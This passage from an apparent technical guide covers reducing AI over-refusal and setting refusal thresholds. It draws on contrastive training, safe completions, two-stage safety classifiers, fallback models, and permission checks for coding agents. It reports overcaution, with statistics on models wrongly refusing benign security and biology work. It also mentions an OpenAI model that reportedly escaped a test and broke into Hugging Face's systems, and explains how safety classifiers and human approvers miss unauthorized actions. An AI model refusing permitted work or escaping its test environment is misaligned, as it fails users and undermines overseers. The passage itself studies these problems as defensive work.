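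A language model has too many weights to calculate K exactly, so the researchers approximated it using the most likely first words and part of the network. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes were highly similar, and their similarity hardly changed during ordinary safety training. That fits the claim that the similarity comes from pretraining, but the researchers didn't track it during pretraining. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes also came from XSTest, where one group consists of minimal edits of the other, so some of the similarity comes from how the test set was built.

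Contrastive refinement adds a short stage before ordinary safety training:

1. Take 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset.
2. Record the model's internal representation of each prompt at a middle layer.
3. Compare the prompts by the cosine of the angle between their representations. Adjust the model to bring prompts from the same group above 0.75 and prompts from different groups below 0.25. Pairs further from these targets get a stronger push. Keep the layers after the middle one fixed.
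4. Train the model as usual on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.

The extra stage took less than a minute of GPU time. The table compares it with ordinary safety training, and with ordinary training that also includes the safe XSTest prompts. The false refusals are on OR-Bench, which none of the methods used for training:

| Model | False refusals, ordinary | False refusals, XSTest prompts added | False refusals, contrastive | Safe replies to harmful prompts, same order |
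|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% | 72%, 77%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% | 95%, 95%, 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% | 93%, 91%, 91% |

Adding the safe prompts to the training data helped only one of the three models, perhaps because 250 prompts have little influence among 21,000 examples. The contrastive stage used the same prompts and reduced false refusals in all three. For the smallest model, another table in the paper implies 7% instead of 17%, but a check with two other graders supports the higher figure. The method also cut refusals on XSTest to between 2% and 7%, but the training included those prompts.

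The stage lowered Llama 3's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and an automatic judge preferred the two larger models' replies to those of the ordinary versions only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that pushing the representations apart must reduce K, but one step is invalid because it replaces an upper limit with a smaller quantity. Their measurement that K did fall is better evidence.

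The two groups of prompts also came from different sources, so the model could have learned to separate them partly by style. The gains on OR-Bench suggest it learned more than that. True boundary pairs would be a stricter test, because the prompts in each pair would share a source and a subject.

### Safe completions

So far, the right decision for each request has been either to answer or to refuse, but sometimes the right reply is in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its reply instead of the request.

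Two requests for the same details of how to ignite a firework composition from a distance illustrate the problem. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one. When given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

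The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. Then reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, refines those choices. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, so it earns 0.2. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns only 0.1. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training favors it. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

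Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method produced safer replies to dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe replies to plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

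GPT-5 also did better than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

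Safe completions therefore reduce two kinds of borderline error. A legitimate question that sounds risky gets some help, and a disguised harmful request is less likely to get a full answer. But the model still has to distinguish safe from unsafe amounts of detail.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well 20 models draw that line. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 had the best average score for replies that were both safe and helpful, 0.56 out of 1. Averaged over all 20 models, unsafe replies to dual-use prompts depended on the form of the answer:

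| Form of answer | Share unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the request | 52% |
| General answer on the same topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |

Leaving out step-by-step detail didn't make replies safer, because a general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Turning the request into a safer task, similar to GPT-5's offer of a supplier checklist, worked much better. This suggests that training should reward such replies more than vague ones.

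Wording still mattered too. Models answered all five versions of a dual-use prompt safely 53% of the time, answered all five unsafely 21% of the time, and gave a mixture 25% of the time. Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of reply was appropriate. GPT-5.4 often answered that a limited reply or a refusal was appropriate, even though it had given neither. More labeled requests would probably do little to reduce such errors, since the model already classifies the request correctly.

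An AI model graded all these replies. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a human rater typically differed from the other raters by 0.56 points. So the large differences between forms of answer are more reliable than the exact rates.

Safe completions can also hide false refusals. XSTest counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, and GPT-5's reply about the firework comes close to that. A licensed technician still doesn't get the numbers, but a team that counts only flat refusals would record no error.

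The method doesn't remove the boundary between requests either. Under OpenAI's policy, a model must refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even if it would give the same information to others. Boundary pairs remain useful for teaching that distinction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the refusal boundary unchanged but makes the refusals more constructive.

The method also did not transfer well to images at first. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read both pictures and text. GPT-5 models had the highest average rate of safe completions of any model family, at only 7.9%.

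### A procedure for making pairs

A team can start with a few hundred pairs and add more where errors persist:

1. Choose borderline requests with settled labels. For each, write down the fact that decides the label, such as whether the text targets a particular person.
2. Write a second request that changes only that fact. Keep the subject, length, tone and level of detail the same. Start from acceptable requests as often as from unacceptable ones.
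3. Have people label each half separately, without seeing the other half or the intended answer. Drop or rewrite the pair if they don't put the halves on opposite sides.
4. Write a refusal for the unacceptable half. For the acceptable half, use the model's own answer, after checking that it isn't a refusal.
5. Set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing. Keep both halves of a pair, and all pairs on the same subject, in the same group.
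6. Train on the rest together with ordinary requests, then count both kinds of error on the test pairs and on a broader set.

Pairs can fail if a word or grammatical form reveals which request is acceptable. In the examples that López-Ávila and colleagues publish, the acceptable requests are questions that begin with "What", and the unacceptable ones are commands with verbs such as "Advocate" or "Write". A model could do well on those by answering questions and refusing commands. The same generator made the test pairs, so a good test score wouldn't rule out this shortcut. OR-Bench has a similar weakness. Its rewriting model was told not to use words such as "safe" and "legal", but some of the published prompts still contain them.

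To find such shortcuts, the team can train a simple classifier that only counts words and test it on new pairs. Guessing would get half right, so if the classifier gets 90%, the team should look at the words it relies on most. Some may express the rule itself, such as "insecurities" in the request about the neighbor. For the other words, the team should write pairs that reverse the pattern, such as an acceptable command (a speech for a general audience) and an unacceptable question (what to say to frighten the neighbor out of voting).

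The style of synthetic prompts is a problem when real users write differently. López-Ávila and colleagues found that a model trained on the unacceptable halves of their pairs refused fewer violations than one trained on prompts of controlled length. The gap was largest for requests of two to eight words, which real users often send. Generated prompts can also contain false facts. One of the published acceptable requests is about Pakistan after "the 2019 military coup", which never happened, so a good reply must correct the user. Real requests from the team's own logs are the best starting point, and people should write at least some of the test pairs.

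Wrong labels are especially damaging because a pair needs two correct ones. If each half has a 5% chance of a wrong label, about one pair in ten contains an error. Usually both halves then have the same label, and the pair no longer marks a boundary. Labels must also fit the team's own policy. One request labeled unacceptable in the political study asks for a compelling argument that Pakistan should disband its army. OpenAI allows persuasive writing for a general audience, so a team that follows similar rules would have to relabel that request as acceptable.

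## How to set thresholds and send uncertain cases to review

After training, the team has to decide what the system does with each score. It can allow a case, refuse it, or send it to review, which means passing it to a stronger classifier or a person. The best choice depends on how likely the case is to be a violation and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The three-way rule

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to guess. The same reasoning gives a rule for refusals. Suppose a false refusal has a loss of 1, a missed violation has a loss of 20 and a review has a loss of 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If q is the chance that a request is a violation, the expected loss is 20q for allowing it, 1 − q for refusing it and 0.5 for reviewing it.

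The system should allow a request when q is below 2.5%, because the expected loss from allowing it, 20q, is then below the review loss of 0.5. It should refuse when q is above 50%, because the expected loss from refusing, 1 − q, is then below 0.5. It should send the rest to review. In general, if a false refusal has a loss of F, a missed violation M and a review R, the cutoffs are R/M and 1 − R/F.

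Without review, the system should refuse a request when 20q exceeds 1 − q, that is, when q is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Chance of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of refusing | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 16.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Review helps most when a request has a 4.8% chance of being harmful, where it cuts the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.50. At even odds it doesn't help, because refusing has the same expected loss as review. Uncertainty sampling picks requests with even odds, so it misses the ones that most need review, which are about 95% likely to be harmless.

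The two cutoffs also depend on different penalties. If a team raises the penalty for a missed violation from 20 to 200, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25% and the upper one stays at 50%. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes are cruder, since they move every controversial case to one side. The rule also applies to an agent that can ask its user to approve an action, with the user as the reviewer.

### When reviewers make mistakes

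Suppose the reviewer gets a share e of both kinds of request wrong. The cost of a review is then

0.5 + 20eq + e(1 − q)

and the band of requests worth reviewing shrinks:

| Reviewer's error rate | Allow below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 24% or more | no review | no review |

Reviewer errors move the upper cutoff much further than the lower one. A likely violation sent to review may get through, a loss of 20, while refusing it immediately risks a loss of only 1. With a reviewer who misses 10% of violations but never refuses a harmless request, the review band runs from 2.8% to 17%. With one who refuses 10% of harmless requests but misses no violations, it runs from 3.0% to 44%. Teams should therefore measure the two error rates separately.

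Assuming that reviewers have a constant error rate is also optimistic, because they make most of their mistakes on close calls. If competent labelers disagree about a kind of request, the policy's owner should decide once how to handle it, instead of leaving each case to whoever is on shift.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score is often a poor estimate of one. A classifier is calibrated if about 2% of the requests it scores at 2% are violations, and the same holds for every other score. Poor calibration can put the cutoff in the wrong place, though it doesn't harm a classifier used only to rank cases.

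Suppose a system allows 10,000 requests, each with a score of 2%. If the score is accurate, 200 are violations and cost 4,000 in total, less than the 5,000 it would cost to review all 10,000 requests. If the true share is 6%, the 600 violations cost 12,000, and the team should have reviewed every request. The lower of Qwen3Guard's two calibration errors, 3 points, is larger than the distance from zero to the lower cutoff.

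To fix this, a team can label a random sample of live requests within each score range and use the share that are violations as q. The low score ranges need many labels. If 400 requests contain 10 violations, the estimate is 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 4.6%, so the team can't tell whether to allow such requests or review them. With 40 violations in 1,600 requests, the interval narrows to between 1.8% and 3.4%.

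### When reviewers can't read everything

Suppose 50,000 requests a week fall in the review band, between 2.5% and 50%, but reviewers have time for only 10,000. The team should raise R, the penalty it assigns to each review, until the band contains only 10,000 requests. The band runs from 3.5% to 30% at R = 0.7, from 4% to 20% at 0.8, and from 4.5% to 10% at 0.9. If R keeps rising, the band closes at about 4.8%, the cutoff without review. The system allows requests below the new band and refuses those above it.

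A team that instead sends reviewers the requests nearest to even odds wastes most of the reviewers' time. Compared with refusing the requests, ten thousand reviews save 500 in total at q = 45% and 4,500 at q = 5%.

When a user needs an answer today, a review that takes two days is worse than a refusal. The user is just as badly off, and the review also takes up a reviewer's time.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

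A person can't read a chatbot's reply while the user waits for it, so the reviewer of live requests is usually another classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. As Claude writes a reply, a linear classifier called a probe scores the exchange from the model's internal representations. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.
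2. If the score is under a threshold, the reply continues. Otherwise the exchange goes to a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the reply together.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The scores are logarithms of odds. If the odds of a violation are 4 to 1 according to the probe and 1 to 50 according to the second classifier, the combined odds are about 1 to 2.7. A low score from the second classifier can therefore outweigh a high score from the probe.

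The probe never refuses anything by itself. As Anthropic explains in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this lets the first stage raise many more false alarms without frustrating users. The three-way rule leads to the same design when the penalty for review is small. With a penalty of 0.01, the system should allow requests below 0.05% and refuse without review only above 99%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, the system normally records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. For a million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

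Anthropic compares the 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version of its classifiers, a fall of 87%. But the paper also measured the older design again, along with two intermediate ones:

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
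| Two stages, without a probe | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate was just under a third lower than 0.073%, so most of the 87% drop probably came from other changes, such as the thresholds, the training data and the traffic itself. Adding a second stage hardly changed the refusal rate (0.038% to 0.036%) but saved compute. In the version without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Each exchange therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, the figure is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

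The refusal rate counts every refusal, including correct ones, so at most 0.05% of the traffic was wrongly refused. The refusal rate doesn't show how many violations the system missed. A violation that the first-stage probe lets through never reaches the second stage, so if the probe catches 98% of violations and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all violations.

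For the older design and the single-exchange classifier, the researchers chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead of basing them on how bad each kind of error is. This is simpler than calibrating probabilities, but on Anthropic's own traffic the exchange classifier refused only 0.038%, less than half the intended share. A fixed refusal rate also implies a judgment about how many false refusals are worth accepting to avoid one missed violation, but nobody has stated that number.

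The probe scores a reply continuously, so longer replies have more chances of a false flag, and one flag blocks everything after it. If each word had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false flag, a 1,000-word reply would have about a 1% chance of getting one. The probe therefore uses a running average of its scores, so that a single odd word can't stop a harmless answer.

### Handing the request to another model

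According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 use the same two stages, but they handle flagged requests differently. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which the company calls a fallback, and the user saw a notice. Early on, just under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. That is about a hundred times the 0.05% rate in the earlier test, but a session can contain many requests, and the new safeguards covered far more topics.

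Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags on harmless coding and debugging |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | New cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool |

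The June change closed a gap that outside researchers had found. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a range of requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this range the "safety margin", which is different from the three margins defined earlier. Under the three-way rule, this margin results from a low cutoff. With a cutoff of 4.8%, the system refuses requests right at the line even though about 19 out of 20 of them are harmless.

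The August improvement came from better classifier scores. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked, as described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It then rewrote the classifier's rules to list harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained it on new data. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

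In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic attributes part of the 60% reduction in September to a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. The announcement also describes the reduction as 60% fewer false positives, but a block that was correct under the old policy was not a false positive. All these later figures are relative, so they don't show what share of sessions is affected now.

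The company's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers Fable 5.2. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. According to the page, users should expect "high fallback rates" even for routine security tasks.

OpenAI has used the same approach. *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that move suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a "very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. The checks applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to check single requests in most cases.

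### Why a weaker answer changes the cutoff

A fallback to a weaker model harms a legitimate user less than a refusal does, so the system should flag more requests. Suppose a wrong fallback counts as a loss of 0.2 instead of 1, and the weaker model gives no dangerous help. The system should then switch models once 20q exceeds 0.2(1 − q), which happens when q passes about 1% instead of 4.8%.

Adding a fallback to a weaker model can reduce total harm and still affect many more people. Suppose 30,000 requests each have a 2% chance (q) of being a violation. A system that can only allow or refuse should allow them all, and the 600 expected violations add up to a harm of 12,000. A system with a fallback should send them all to the weaker model, which gives 29,400 legitimate users a worse answer but lowers the total harm to 5,880.

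Fallback is less useful if the weaker model also gives harmful help. When its answer to a violation causes a loss of 5, the cutoff rises only to 1.3%. When its answer is as harmful as the stronger model's, switching has no benefit, and the choice is again between allowing, refusing and review.

The loss from a wrong fallback isn't 0.2 for every user, however. A student with a question about cells may not notice the difference, while a security analyst may have chosen Fable 5 for the ability that the fallback removes. A wrong flag can also make later replies worse, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The original message can then trigger the same safeguard again.

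For software built on Fable 5, a flag may still lead to a plain refusal because, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes, developers have to turn on fallback themselves. Anthropic's own results suggest that this can matter a lot. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero wherever a safeguard was triggered. Its total was 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5, although other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

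A block can also cost the user money. Under Anthropic's current rules, users pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before any reply begins, including those blocked by the biology classifier. Anthropic charges for these blocks only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

### Complaints from users and security teams

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that the system sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8.

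Whether these were errors depends on the policy in force. At launch, Anthropic told developers that every topic related to biology and cybersecurity would fall back, so the classifier was following a very broad rule. After relaunching the model in July, Anthropic published a narrower list that treats secure coding, debugging, log analysis and incident response as benign, and any blocks on them as likely false positives. Under that list, what Suiche and Lee reported would be errors.

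A false refusal can also do far more harm than usual during an attack. David Bianco of Cisco's security group Talos describes such a case in *The safety penalty* (2026). In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, its main cloud model refused the forensic work, and switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the response. If we set the harm of a false refusal at 10 in such an emergency, the cutoff without review rises from 4.8% to 33%.

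Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His account and the researchers' reports show which work the classifiers flag wrongly, but not how often.

Verifying users can help, because the missing fact is often who is asking. Suppose 5% of requests to test a network's defenses come from attackers, but only 0.1% of those from verified security staff do. With a cutoff of 4.8%, the system should refuse unverified users and allow verified staff, even if the wording of their requests is the same. Anthropic and OpenAI run programs that give vetted users looser safeguards.

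### Signs that a threshold is wrong

When reviewers overturn nearly every flag, the team is probably reviewing too much. At the costs used above, a review is worthwhile only if at least 2.5% of the requests at that score are violations. If reviewers overturn 99% of flags, only 1% are violations, and allowing all the flagged requests would have cost less. A 99% overturn rate is not a problem in Anthropic's second stage, because automated reviews cost so little.

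If reviewers overturn almost no flags, the system could refuse most of those requests directly. It may also be allowing violations that score just under the lower cutoff, so the team should review a sample of requests in that range. The low overturn rate may also mean that reviewers have started to accept every flag without checking it, which the team can detect by mixing in requests with known labels.

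The team should look separately at requests close to each cutoff, because a problem at either end of the band may not show up in the average. If fewer than 2.5% of requests just above the lower cutoff are violations, the team should raise that cutoff. If more than half of those just below the upper cutoff are violations, the system can start refusing at a lower score.

Errors that cluster in one subject or language are another warning sign. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat overall. An error rate can be low overall but high in one subject. If all 500 refusals in a million requests were mistakes about biology, and biology made up 1% of traffic, the system would wrongly refuse 5% of biology requests.

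If the scores still rank requests correctly within the group, as they did in most of the rare languages in the June 2026 study, the group needs its own calibration or threshold. If harmless and harmful requests in the group get the same scores, no threshold will separate them, and the team has to retrain the classifier or give it more information.

Bianco advises security teams to track how often the models they use refuse requests. If the refusal rate jumps while the team's work stays the same, the provider has probably changed a classifier or a threshold, as Anthropic did on June 30.

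## How to decide when an agent must ask before acting

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, so its own actions affect which cases it learns from, whereas a content filter judges the requests that users send it. An agent that never deletes anything never learns which deletions its user would have allowed, and one that deletes the wrong folder may be corrected too late. The perceptron's bound caps the number of errors, which is little help if a single error can wipe out a customer database. An agent therefore has to learn while staying within limits it doesn't fully know, and it needs a rule for when to stop and ask.

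### Safe linear bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the result of that action. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, add a limit that the learner must respect in every round. An action is a list of numbers, x, and its average loss is μ·x, where μ is an unknown list of weights. The action is safe if

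μ·(Bx) ≤ c

The learner knows the limit c and the matrix B, which sets how each part of an action counts toward the limit. It sees a noisy version of the loss but never the left side of the inequality. Its regret is the total extra loss compared with always taking x*, the best safe action. The safety gap is the distance between that action and the limit:

Δ = c − μ·(Bx*)

Suppose an agent copies backups to a shared server. Larger batches finish sooner, but the load must not exceed 100. Each gigabyte adds 2 units of load, though the agent knows only that it adds between 1.8 and 2.2. The largest batch the agent can be sure is safe is therefore 100/2.2, or about 45 gigabytes. If no one needs a batch larger than 40 gigabytes, the best action produces a load of 80, which leaves a safety gap of 20 below the limit, and the agent can already take that action. If a larger batch is always more useful,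 the best batch is 50 gigabytes and the gap is zero. Even after the agent narrows its estimate to between 1.98 and 2.02, it can't be sure that a batch above about 49.5 gigabytes is safe.

The method that Amani and colleagues propose, Safe-LUCB, explores cautiously before it tries to do well:

1. Choose random actions from a small set that is safe for every μ the learner considers possible, and record the losses. If a gigabyte can't add more than 5 units of load, batches of up to 20 gigabytes belong to this set.
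2. After a fixed number of rounds, estimate μ and work out the range of values that fit the data.
3. Keep only the actions that respect the limit for every μ in that range.
4. Among those, take the action with the lowest loss under the most favorable μ in the range. Then update the estimate and repeat from step 3.

If the learner knows that the gap is positive and roughly how large it is, it can explore just long enough for the best action to enter the set in step 3. The exploration needed grows like 1/Δ², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the exploration, just as halving the margin quadruples the perceptron's bound. After that, the limit adds nothing to the regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows like √T over T rounds, and no method improves on that rate even without a limit.

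If the gap is zero or unknown, the regret guarantee over T rounds weakens from about √T to about T^(2/3). Exploring for N rounds adds at most about N to the regret and leaves an error of about 1/√N in the estimate. The learner then has to stay that far short of the limit in each remaining round, which adds about T/√N in total. The sum is smallest when N is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants.

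Amani and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the gap while exploring and stops exploring once it has done enough. It did better in their simulation, but they have no separate proof for it. They left open whether any method can beat T^(2/3) when the gap is zero.

Their proofs assume that doing nothing is always safe. That is true of the backup agent, but not of an agent halfway through moving a database, where stopping may leave the data unusable.

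### When the agent can measure the limit

An action right at the limit is hard for Safe-LUCB to learn partly because it never measures how close the action is to the limit. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) gives the learner a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity, such as the server's load, after every action. Regret then grows like √T even if the best action lies exactly on the limit. The learner adds more random noise than usual to its reward estimate to make up for its caution about safety. The noise leads it to try enough different actions to expand the set known to be safe, without a separate exploration phase.

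Their bound also grows with the number of features d, as d^(3/2)√T. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, prove a bound that grows as d√T for a method that picks the most promising direction and then scales the action back until it is certainly safe. With 100 features and a million rounds, d√T is 100,000, while d^(3/2)√T is a million, which guarantees almost nothing because it equals the number of rounds.

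Tolerating small violations helps more. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows that when the constraints are unknown, every method has some problem on which its regret or its total violation over T rounds grows at least like √T, even if the alternatives to the best action are clearly worse or clearly unsafe. But if violations smaller than some fixed tolerance don't count, the paper's method keeps both regret and the remaining violations to about (log T)². Such a tolerance suits a server that can run slightly over its target load for an hour, but not an agent that emails customer records to the wrong address.

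Permission is also harder to measure than server load. An agent can read a disk meter or a spending total, but no instrument shows how close a command is to exceeding what the user authorized. The agent can find that out only by asking the user or trying the command.

### Learning by asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), which the learner never observes. The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the learner's own.

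Their first result is that for any learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds, there is a problem where the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 equally common groups, and the learner can't use an answer about one group to judge the others. In each group, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Asking one question in each group, 10,000 in all, would solve this problem, but a harder problem can have more groups.

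The positive result requires that the mentor's policy come from a known family that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where errors are harmless. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and does the following in each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate at random according to the weights, and see what it would do.
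3. Check whether the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation. If so, take it. If not, ask.

Step 1 limits how often the learner differs from the mentor, and step 3 limits the damage when it does. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as T grows, but the speed depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. For a million rounds, the formulas give these figures, leaving out constants and logarithms:

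| Features | Rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

A language model has thousands of features, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful at any realistic number of rounds. The algorithm's approach of acting alone in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones may still help.

### How human approvers differ from the mentor

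The result rests on these assumptions about the mentor:

- The mentor never changes its policy.
- If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one.
- The mentor answers at once, by showing what it would do.

The regret also only compares the learner with the mentor, so a low regret means little unless the mentor is almost always safe.

People who approve an agent's actions get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic sells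 the product that includes this check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of prompts, which also suggests that many don't read them.

An approver this unreliable may not be worth asking. With the losses used earlier for the three-way cost rule, asking can have the lowest loss only if the approver catches more than about half of the unauthorized actions.

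People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

Similar situations can also require different decisions. Deleting a folder of test results is fine if the user owns it and wrong if a colleague does, though the two commands may differ by one word. *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests guardrails on this with 40 scenarios, each in four authorization contexts. An agent that measures similarity by a command's wording will treat such cases as familiar and won't ask, so it has to compare the owner and the environment too.

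Finally, people answer late, so an agent that works overnight may wait until morning for a reply. A user who comes back to 30 questions has little reason to read each one carefully. Users also usually just approve or refuse the proposed action, which teaches the agent less than seeing the correct action would.

### Permission checks in coding agents

Because of these problems, developers now let a second model approve most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers. The first, reading and searching files, needs no check. Neither does the second, editing files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later. Everything else goes to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action.

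The classifier makes a quick decision first and reasons only about actions that it flags. Anthropic reports the following error rates:

| Stage | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Missed, of 52 real unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

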